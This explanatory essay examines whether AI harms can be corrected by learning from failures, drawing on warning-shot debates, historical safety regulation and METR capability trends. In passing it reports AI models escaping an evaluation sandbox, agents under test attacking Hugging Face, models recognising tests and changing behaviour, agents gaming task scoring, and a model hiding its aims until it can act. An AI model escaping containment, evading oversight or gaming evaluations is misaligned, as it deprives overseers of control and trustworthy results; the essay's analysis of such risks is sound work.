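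Adoption is slower still where mistakes can do serious harm. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned in a few hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars have taken more than two decades because they have to learn on real roads, and developers could not safely make each round of testing much larger than the last. Kapoor and Narayanan also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as estimating criminal risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. When a dangerous new use appears, they want governments to regulate it. After the stock market's Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading may have contributed, new rules introduced circuit breakers to curb trading.

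One of their examples shows how learning from failures can put people at risk. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so in testing it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made. Hospital use exposed a fault that testing had missed, which is consistent with the correction forecast, but patients were exposed to the tool's errors in the meantime.

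The claim most open to dispute, restated in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, so the speed of development matters less. The GitHub episode is a small counterexample, since the model got out of its sandbox during an internal evaluation. The Hugging Face attack, which also came from agents under test, is a larger one. Kapoor and Narayanan can reply that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, for instance in the security of the servers it attacks. That's true, but slow adoption then counts against their argument, because a hospital that takes years to adopt new software will also take years to adopt new defences.

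### Four conditions for learning in time

Learning from failure involves several steps, and it can break down at any of them. Somebody has to notice the failure, people have to survive it and be able to respond, they have to repair the fault before it can do much more damage, and the repair has to work on later systems. This gives four conditions:

- *Visibility:* someone who can repair the fault, or make others repair it, notices it.
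- *Bounded failure:* the first bad failure is small enough to recover from.
- *Speed:* correction is faster than the growth of possible damage.
- *Carry-over:* what people learn from one model still applies to the next.

A failure can be harmless and still be impossible to reverse. OpenAI quickly closed the model's GitHub post, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model that another company was evaluating, also found the post and used its ideas. The post only described a trick for training small language models faster. If it had contained instructions for a weapon, people would have read them before OpenAI closed it.

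The speed condition depends on the response lag. Suppose, for illustration, that the damage a fault could do doubles every 4 months. After a lag of *L* months, it has grown by a factor of 2^(*L*/4). If the fault could have done $200 million of damage when it first occurred, it could do about $280 million after 2 months, which is still level two on the scale of harm, and $1.6 billion after 12 months, which is level three. The company would have a little over nine months before the possible damage passed $1 billion.

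These numbers are invented. Researchers have measured doubling times for several AI abilities, but possible damage could grow at a different rate, since it also depends on how well the targets defend themselves.

A second question is how many lesser incidents people will see before a serious one. Suppose that each incident is serious with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that exactly *k* lesser incidents come first is (1 − *p*)^*k* × *p*, and the expected number is (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is 99 if *p* is 1% and 3 if *p* is 25%. A serious incident could also come early by chance. The probability that at least one of the first ten incidents is serious is about 10% if *p* is 1% and about 94% if *p* is 25%.

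How much a company can learn from 99 minor incidents before a serious one depends on how quickly they occur. If there are ten a month and the company takes two months to respond, it could make several rounds of repairs before the serious incident. If all 99 happened in the same week, it would have plenty of evidence but would not have time to act on it.

In reality *p* would also change. Repairs would lower it, and more capable models would raise it if nothing else changed. If *p* doubled every 4 months, it would rise from 1% to 25% in about 19 months, and the expected number of warnings would fall from 99 to 3. A long run of harmless incidents is therefore better evidence about the models that caused them than about their successors.

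This is also why it matters whether lessons from one model carry over to the next. Even OpenAI, in the 2025 statement of its doctrine, calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Repairs outside the model probably last longer than repairs inside it. A patched server stays patched when a new model comes out, although the new model may find another way in. Training that corrected the old model's behaviour may have to be repeated and tested again for the new one.

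### When correction becomes expensive

Amodei's argument for acting early uses the dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time people know what harm a technology does, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For AI, this threatens the speed condition more than the visibility condition. A developer may find a serious fault in a model after thousands of businesses have built products on it, and withdrawing the model would then break those products.

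Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily reverse. Releasing a model in stages fits that advice if the developer can withdraw the model. OpenAI could pause access to its long-running model because the model ran on systems that OpenAI controlled. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The dilemma is also weaker for harms that have already appeared, because lawmakers don't need a forecast to know about them. A review in the online legal journal Jotwell observes that Kapoor and Narayanan's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation.

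### Accidents in complex systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow raised a more pessimistic objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he developed from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow thought that serious accidents were inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures combine in unexpected ways, and tightly coupled, so that each failure quickly causes another and operators have no time to step in. Extra safety devices may not prevent these accidents, because each device is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

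Wildavsky (1979) drew a different lesson from the same accident. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written four days after the reactor failed, he denied that the breakdown refuted his views. He thought accidents suggest that risk is part of life. But he and Perrow agreed that how bad an accident can get matters a great deal. Perrow would have tolerated many accident-prone technologies and abandoned only those, such as nuclear weapons, whose accidents could be catastrophic. A chatbot that answers one person at a time is loosely coupled, since a bad answer goes no further unless that person acts on it. Hundreds of agents that exchange messages and share tools are much more like the systems that worried Perrow.

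Some researchers replied that good organisations can prevent the accidents Perrow considered inevitable. In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at Berkeley studied *high-reliability organisations*, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which ran dangerous operations with very few accidents. Their staff reported their own small mistakes, trained constantly and had backups for essential people and equipment. On a carrier's deck, even a junior sailor who saw a danger could stop a landing.

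AI developers could copy much of this, and a company that rewards staff for reporting faults will notice more of them. But these organisations learned from drills and near misses rather than accidents, because a single accident could be disastrous. They also repeated the same operations thousands of times with equipment that changed slowly, while AI companies replace their models every few months. Lodge (2009), a study of how governments manage risk, notes that different technologies need different organisational responses to normal accidents. A good safety record can also mislead. American nuclear weapons had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion, but in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) Scott Sagan found a series of alarming near misses in how they were handled.

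### Failures that outsiders cannot see

Failures are harder to see when companies deploy models internally. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses the models it has released, but covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began a new process for reporting safety issues internally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, and that the state's attorney general said Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the lawsuit's allegation is even roughly right, the company had many more warnings than the public knew about.

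A company can learn from a failure that it keeps secret, but competitors that may have the same fault learn nothing, and no regulator can check the repair. Secrecy also distorts the estimate of *p*. If companies can hide trivial incidents but not serious ones, the public will underestimate the number of incidents and overestimate the share that turn serious.

OpenAI now lets some outside organisations assess it from within. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The team will examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions and whether any model tried to do so during internal use. Apollo is allowed to publish unfavourable findings,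 but it can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors with a narrow brief can check for the faults they were hired to find, but they are less likely to come across one that nobody had imagined, which is the kind that trial and error is supposed to reveal. Von Arx similarly says that employees help outsiders find their blind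 spots.

Developers can also miss faults. More capable models sometimes recognise an artificial test and change their behaviour, as OpenAI acknowledges in an article summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* ("OpenAI has found a blind spot in AI safety"). If a developer trains the model on the tests it failed, the model may learn to behave well only when it recognises a test. This makes monitoring in real use more valuable, but a fault may still stay hidden until the model can do harm.

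### Warning shots

A *warning shot* is a limited incident that persuades people to act before a larger one occurs. If warning shots work, the correction forecast could hold even where companies change too slowly on their own, because the public and governments would force them to change faster.

The Institute for Security and Technology says in its *Q&A* (2026) that people would probably lose control of an AI system gradually and then suddenly, so there may be early signs. *Warning shots*, an essay written after the Hugging Face incident, sets out the view that people care about AI risk but aren't paying attention, so even an incident with little harm could help by getting their attention. According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, Amodei had said that he would support much stronger regulation if there were clearer evidence of imminent danger. After the Hugging Face incident, he called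 for pacing, and Altman promised outside evaluators.

But Amodei was already worried. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that an incident works as a warning only for people who already know what kind of event would confirm that AI is dangerous. The essayist Gwern likewise calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern's example is Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that behaved erratically in long conversations. Some people saw an alarming failure of control, others saw a minor bug that was easy to patch, and the investor Marc Andreessen posted "FREE SYDNEY".

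*Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives three requirements for a warning shot. The event must surprise people, they must blame AI for it, and it must turn them against further AI development. The third is the hardest to meet, because an attack by AI agents may instead persuade people to buy more AI for defence.

Even a disaster might not change sceptics' minds about the largest risks. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics would have raised their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25% after a series of AI incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. These figures are second-hand, and they measure beliefs rather than actions. Someone who still thought extinction very unlikely could support strict rules to prevent another 100,000 deaths.

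There might also be no warning. *Warning shots* argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, and that a smaller one is far from guaranteed to come first. A model that was hiding its aims would have reason to wait until it could achieve them. But frightening people takes much less ability than taking over a country, so a weaker model, or one that acted too soon, might well reveal the danger earlier.

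Competition may stop companies from acting on a warning even when everyone understands it. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt the winner and the loser equally. A simplified version shows why even a huge catastrophe may not deter either company. Suppose the first company to deploy a powerful AI wins a prize worth 10, the second gets nothing, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each company loses 100. Going first is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and going second −20. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, which is worth 0, but a company that expects its rival to deploy does better by going first. If each would lose 1,000 instead, the values are −192 and −200, and going first is still better by 8.

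The result depends on the rival deploying anyway. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the players choose before the race begins. In that model, a large enough risk of catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable, because each player's caution helps to prevent it.

In Tan's model, a warning shot makes everyone more afraid but leaves the advantage of going first in place. It would slow the race only if it led governments or companies to share the prize or make each company pay for the harm it causes others. With two competitors, Tan calculates that this liability would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in the catastrophe. If California wins its lawsuit, incidents will become more expensive for OpenAI, but the penalty would probably be far below that amount.

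## Historical comparison: how other technologies acquired their safety rules

Older technologies offer some evidence of how long safeguards take to arrive, which can't be worked out from theory. The five cases below are mostly American and cover two medicines, air travel, nuclear power and genetic engineering. Three facts matter in each case: what people knew before anyone was hurt, how bad the harm was, and how long a safeguard took to follow.

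### Two drug disasters

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforced the 1906 drug law, had recommended a complete revision of the law in 1933, according to the FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law History*. It also exhibited harmful products that were legal, including an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users. But the bill to revise the law sat in Congress for five years, as the FDA's *Part II* recounts.

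In the summer of 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug that was safe as a tablet or powder. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance in its laboratory, then sent out 633 shipments. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, points out that a few animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. The journals had already reported that the solvent could damage the kidneys.

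In 1937, Massengill's medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people in 15 states, many of them children with sore throats. Shipments began in early September, and doctors in Tulsa reported deaths on 11 October. Massengill first sent telegrams asking for the bottles back without saying that the medicine could kill, and sent a stronger warning only when the FDA insisted. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists then searched for the bottles, and with local officials they recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. At the same death rate, the whole stock could have killed about 4,000 people. The sale would have been legal if Massengill had called the medicine a "solution", and the FDA could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't.

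On 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports, President Roosevelt signed a law requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. Congress could act this quickly because it already had a bill. Earlier deaths had not been enough to get that bill passed, although the FDA's commissioner pointed out that another drug, dinitrophenol, was still killing and blinding people.

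In 1937, Massengill had the commercial incentive that Zuckerberg relies on, since poisoning customers was bad for business. That incentive did little good because the company didn't know its product was dangerous and no law required it to find out.

The 1938 law later limited the damage from thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in 1957. Doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and companies in 46 countries sold it as completely safe. It caused severe birth defects in over 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015), and as many as 40% of the babies with severe damage died. Reports of nerve damage in patients, and then of birth defects, appeared while the drug was on sale, but nobody confirmed that it caused the defects until 1961, when a doctor in Germany and another in Australia did so independently.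 Mice, the usual test animals, are less sensitive to the drug than rabbits or monkeys.

In September 1960, an American company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was inadequate, and she kept refusing under constant pressure from the company, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. The United States had 17 affected births. West Germany, which had no effective drug law, had far more. *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* puts the number at about 5,000, and WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) puts it at more than 2,500.

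Wildavsky argued that nobody can test for a danger they haven't thought of. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide partly answers him, because she didn't have to prove that the drug caused birth defects. She could refuse because the company hadn't proved it safe. But her refusal only delayed the decision, and the drug's use in other countries revealed the danger. If every country had waited for tests on mice, they might all have approved it.

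American protection also had large gaps. The FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* describes how the company gave thalidomide to 1,200 doctors without the agency's knowledge, and *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that about 20,000 patients took it in an unregulated trial. The 1938 law let a company start selling a drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days. Congress again had a bill under way. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, though his main interest was drug prices and misleading advertising. On 10 October 1962, President Kennedy signed amendments that required the FDA's approval before sale, proof that a drug worked, consent from people in trials, and reports of serious side effects.

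### Aviation before and after the 737 MAX

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

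Accident investigators recommended a national reporting system, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set one up in April 1975, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). Because the FAA punishes pilots who break its rules, it asked the space agency NASA to run a permanent version as a neutral third party. NASA's system opened on 15 April 1976, 16 months after the crash. Reporting is voluntary, and analysts remove anything that could identify who filed a report. People who report also get some immunity from punishment, which the FAA's deputy administrator won only after a "significant bureaucratic battle", according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

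By 1997 the system was receiving about 32,000 reports a year, and it now typically receives more than 10,000 a month. Most don't lead to a formal alert. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts to organisations that could act on them. The reports have also influenced rules and training, including a 1981 rule against distractions in the cockpit.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX happened long after aviation's safety rules had matured. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which relied on a single sensor and could push the nose down without the pilot's command. FAA guidance allows pilots 4 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation, but in a 2012 simulator test a Boeing pilot took more than 10 and called the result "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020),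 which Democratic staff wrote, found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA. Boeing also got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It changed the software's design during flight tests but did not redo its analysis of what would happen if parts failed, so the analysis described an earlier version. Similarly, a safety test of last year's AI model does not cover changes made since.

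On 28 October 2018, MCAS misfired on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening and told the crew which switches to use. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day the same aircraft crashed with a different crew, killing 189 people.

The FAA quickly issued emergency instructions, which didn't mention MCAS. In early December its staff estimated that, without a repair, there could be more than 15 further fatal crashes over the fleet's 30-year life. Spread evenly, that is one every two years, which implies about a 25% chance of another crash before July 2019, when the FAA expected the repair. The risk in those first months would have looked lower because the fleet was still far below its expected size. But the estimate also assumed that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly,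 which Boeing's own simulator test gave reason to doubt.

The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people, bringing the total deaths to 346. Authorities grounded the aircraft that month. A Boeing official had told American pilots in November 2018 that the software repair would take perhaps six weeks, yet the MAX was still grounded in September 2020, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*.

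The reporting system could not make up for information that Boeing withheld. Secrecy was only part of the problem, because by December the FAA knew about MCAS and had its own estimate of the risk. Both Boeing and the FAA concluded that the certification had complied with the rules.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody, but it was the worst in American civilian nuclear power up to then. There had been warnings, including a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and public criticism from three General Electric engineers in 1976. Companies applying for a licence had to analyse only accidents in which a single component failed, but at Three Mile Island several things went wrong at once.

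Later that year the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its members' plants and keeps the results confidential. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, describes this self-regulation as a surprising success that transformed the safety of American plants. As the book's title hints, it worked because a serious accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them, so even a careful company had reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country.

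This is the best historical evidence that industry norms can improve safety. Much of what needed fixing was also hard to legislate. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* notes that the official inquiry's recommendations covered managers' involvement, professionalism and learning from experience.

Reactors already needed a federal licence, and the accident led to more regulation and stricter enforcement (The Nation, *After Three Mile Island*), so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from the government. The improvement was also incomplete. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), by POGO, an advocacy group critical of the regulator, counted 76 high-priority safety improvements that at least 62 plants had not fully carried out, some of which the regulator had declared "resolved" as early as 1978. In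 2002, when INPO had existed for more than 20 years, a worker at the Davis-Besse plant found a large rust hole in the top of the reactor vessel.

### Recombinant DNA: limits before any known injury

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. The technique appeared in 1973, and biologists were already discussing its possible hazards at a conference that June. In April 1974 a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg called for a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, according to *Asilomar Conference*. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, to draw up guidelines.

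About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether to lift the halt on certain recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed, though not unanimously, that research should go ahead under strict guidelines, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. They matched the required containment to the estimated hazard of each kind of experiment and advised against some experiments for the time being. The NIH issued its guidelines in July 1976, three years after the first discussion of the hazards, and nobody was known to have been harmed.

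The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA shows that people working on a new technology can agree to limits before it hurts anyone. It is unclear whether the limits prevented harm, because the experiments may have been less dangerous than the scientists feared.

### How long the safeguards took

The table gives the two episodes in aviation separate rows. "From harm" starts when people recognised the harm.

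| Case | Warning | Harm | Safeguard | From warning | From harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide | FDA asks for a new law, 1933 | More than 100 deaths, 1937 | Proof of safety before sale, June 1938 | 5 years | 8 months |
| Thalidomide | Reports of nerve damage, late 1950s | Over 10,000 children with birth defects, many of whom died | FDA approval before sale, October 1962 | Up to 5 years | 11 months |
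| TWA 514 | Near miss, October 1974 | Death of everyone on board, December 1974 | NASA reporting system, April 1976 | 18 months | 16 months |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Simulator test, 2012 | 346 deaths, 2018 and 2019 | Grounding, March 2019 | 6 years | Under 5 months after the first crash |
| Three Mile Island | Fire and engineers' criticism, 1975–76 | No deaths, 1979 | INPO, late 1979 | 3 to 4 years | Under a year |
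| Recombinant DNA | Scientists' discussion, June 1973 | None known | NIH guidelines, July 1976 | 3 years | None |

Where harm came first, the safeguard followed within about 16 months. Warnings alone usually took years to have an effect. This fits the idea that a disaster can act as a warning shot, but bills for both drug laws were already in Congress when the disasters happened. A government that had to start drafting afterward would probably have taken longer.

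The last column also makes the response look faster than it was. Thalidomide had been on sale for about four years before doctors confirmed the harm it caused, so even its withdrawal came more than four years after sales began.

### Why some safeguards came first

Recombinant DNA is the only case in which the limits clearly came before any harm, though American protection against thalidomide comes close. Few laboratories could use the technique in 1974, and Berg's committee consisted of leading researchers, so a small group could speak for most of the people who had to stop. Frontier AI also has only a few leading companies. But if Kapoor and Narayanan are right that models anyone can download are only months behind, an agreement among those companies would cover the most dangerous systems only briefly.

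The pause also had little commercial cost. Stanford University was already trying to patent the DNA technique, but nobody had products to withdraw or customers to disappoint. Boeing had aircraft in service and large orders for more, including 201 of the MAX from Lion Air alone, and grounding the aircraft meant cancelling flights that airlines had already sold. A company that suspends a widely used AI model is in a position much more like Boeing's.

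Nuclear companies had a further reason to cooperate: they shared the consequences of each other's accidents. Drug companies were less exposed to their competitors' mistakes, since Massengill's rivals could truthfully say that they hadn't sold the poison. Whether AI laboratories have the same reason to cooperate depends largely on whether people blame the company or the technology. If customers leave a company whose agents misbehave, as Zuckerberg expects, its competitors can gain from the accident. If the public turns against AI agents in general, the laboratories have a reason to police each other.

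The power to stop a product made a large difference with thalidomide, which Kelsey could refuse to approve. In 1937, the FDA could act against a drug only because its label was misleading. But the FAA also had the power to stop a product and didn't use it after the first MAX crash. Its managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA also delegates some certification work to Boeing's employees. This is a less encouraging precedent for evaluators inside AI companies than the bank supervisors Amodei cites, although his evaluators would come from outside the companies.

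There are too few cases to say which of these conditions matters most. Recombinant DNA had several of them, so its success might have depended on any one or on the combination.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Thalidomide was the same molecule in 1961 as in 1957, so what doctors learned about it stayed true. AI models don't stay the same for that long. If the damage AI could do doubled every 4 months, as in the earlier illustration, it would grow fourfold in the 8 months that Congress took to act in 1937–38 and sixteenfold in the 16 months that aviation took to open its reporting system. These delays were tolerable for products that didn't change, but they could be too long for AI, which keeps getting more capable.

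AI models are also easier to copy than medicines. In 1937, inspectors followed order slips from the factory to the drugstore and recovered almost 98% of the elixir. Nobody could recover every copy of a model this way once people have downloaded its weights. But if a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can shut off access faster than a drug company could recall a medicine.

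Drugs and aircraft also don't resist being tested or stopped. Thalidomide passed tests on mice because mice are less sensitive to it, and a grounded Boeing 737 MAX can't take off by itself. Some AI models can recognise a test or get out of a sandbox, so switching a model off may itself be a safeguard that needs testing.

### The selection problem

Most of these cases are famous because something went wrong. According to an FDA history, 1938 was neither the first nor the last time Congress passed a public health bill only after a medical disaster. But a historian who starts from well-known laws will naturally find the disasters behind them. If a company fixed a fault or a regulator refused a product without publicity, historians may have nothing to write about.

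Suppose safeguards came first for 80 of 100 dangerous technologies and harm came first for the other 20. If historians wrote about all 20 disasters but only 2 of the successes, harm would have come first in 91% of the 22 recorded cases, compared with 20% of all 100 technologies.

When a safeguard prevents harm, its success can easily go unnoticed. Kelsey is famous for refusing to approve thalidomide because other countries approved it and the world saw the harm it caused. If they had all refused it, she might be remembered, if at all, as the official who delayed a useful sleeping pill. NASA has the same difficulty with its reporting system, and admits that the accidents the system has prevented "are unknowable".

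Selection can also hide harm. Doctors traced thalidomide partly because the birth defects were so unusual. A drug that slightly raised the rate of a common illness could have hurt as many people without anyone noticing, so it would not appear in a list of disasters. None of the five cases comes close to level-four harm.

A fairer comparison would list the technologies that experts considered dangerous at the time, regardless of what happened next, and follow each one. The five cases here are better evidence of how long people took to respond than of how often harm came before safety rules.

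## Trend measurements: how fast capabilities and safeguards improve

People can learn from failures in time only if safeguards improve quickly enough to keep up with the damage AI could do. Nobody measures possible damage directly, but researchers measure how quickly several AI abilities are growing, and a few have measured how well particular safeguards work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

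METR, a nonprofit, publishes the best-known measure of general capability, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a set of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, METR pays skilled professionals to do the task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person finishes in 1 hour and another in 4, the task counts as a 2-hour task.

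An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring instead of doing the work. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results to estimate the agent's chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. For example, an agent that completed 90% of 15-minute tasks, half of 2-hour tasks and 10% of 16-hour tasks would have a time horizon of 2 hours. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person, and the agent is typically several times faster.

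When a model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This matters for misuse because an attacker can often try again. If each attempt at a task has a 50% chance of success, five independent attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success, but trying again doesn't help with the tasks that the model always fails.

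METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work, because they are self-contained and a program can score the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole. A model with an 8-hour time horizon therefore can't do everything an experienced employee does in a day. METR expects time horizons for different kinds of work to vary by several orders of magnitude, although those it has studied grow at similar exponential rates.

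### From one hour to more than sixteen

METR originally estimated that time horizons double every 7 months, which makes them about 3.3 times as long each year. In January, METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, gives about 3.5 months for recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. In METR's January figures, time horizons rose from 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025.

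These time horizons depend partly on the choice of tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 137 minutes with the old tasks and 214 minutes with the new ones. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some recent estimates by up to 20%. Changes of this size matter little when the time horizon grows tenfold in a year, but they make it hard to tell a doubling time of 3 months from one of 4.

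A larger difficulty is that METR's tasks are too easy to measure the most capable models precisely, and those models could do the most damage. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model completes nearly every task, the results can't show whether its time horizon is 20 hours or 60. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

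It is also unclear whether growth sped up again in 2026. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts Claude Opus 4.6 only slightly above METR's trend line and well within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several possible curves predicted held-back results, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures. The cause was reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

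### Cyber tasks

Cyberattacks are a more direct route to serious harm than software engineering in general. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. It first estimated that this length doubles every 8 months (about 2.8 times a year), then revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (about 5.9 times a year). By May 2026, when the Institute published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the newest models had exceeded even the faster trend.

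A few models above the trend line could mean that growth has sped up for good, or that it jumped once and will return to its old rate. Only results from later models can show which. The ability to complete longer tasks also doesn't translate directly into more damage, since a real company may notice the intruder, cut off access or restore its systems from backups.

### AI that speeds up AI research

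Capabilities could grow even faster if AI does more of the research that improves AI. The companies' own figures suggest this has begun. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than four-fifths of the code the company published in May 2026, up from "low single-digits" before February 2025, according to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*.

The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how fast research moves, because researchers also have to choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. In a discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader gave the example of researchers who spend half their time coding and can't use extra code to replace any of their other work. Even if AI wrote all their code instantly, they would get at most twice as much done. Other companies have published less that outsiders can check. Google's co-founder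 Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill" (RSI is recursive self-improvement), according to *2027* by the blogger therandomarchivist.

METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's main measure was an index that combines many test scores into one number, so that it can compare models from different years. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, which means Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year.

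METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and use the models mainly as assistants. METR therefore found evidence of faster research but not of full recursive self-improvement.

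The figure of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR thinks the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Lorica reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The index covers only tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison.

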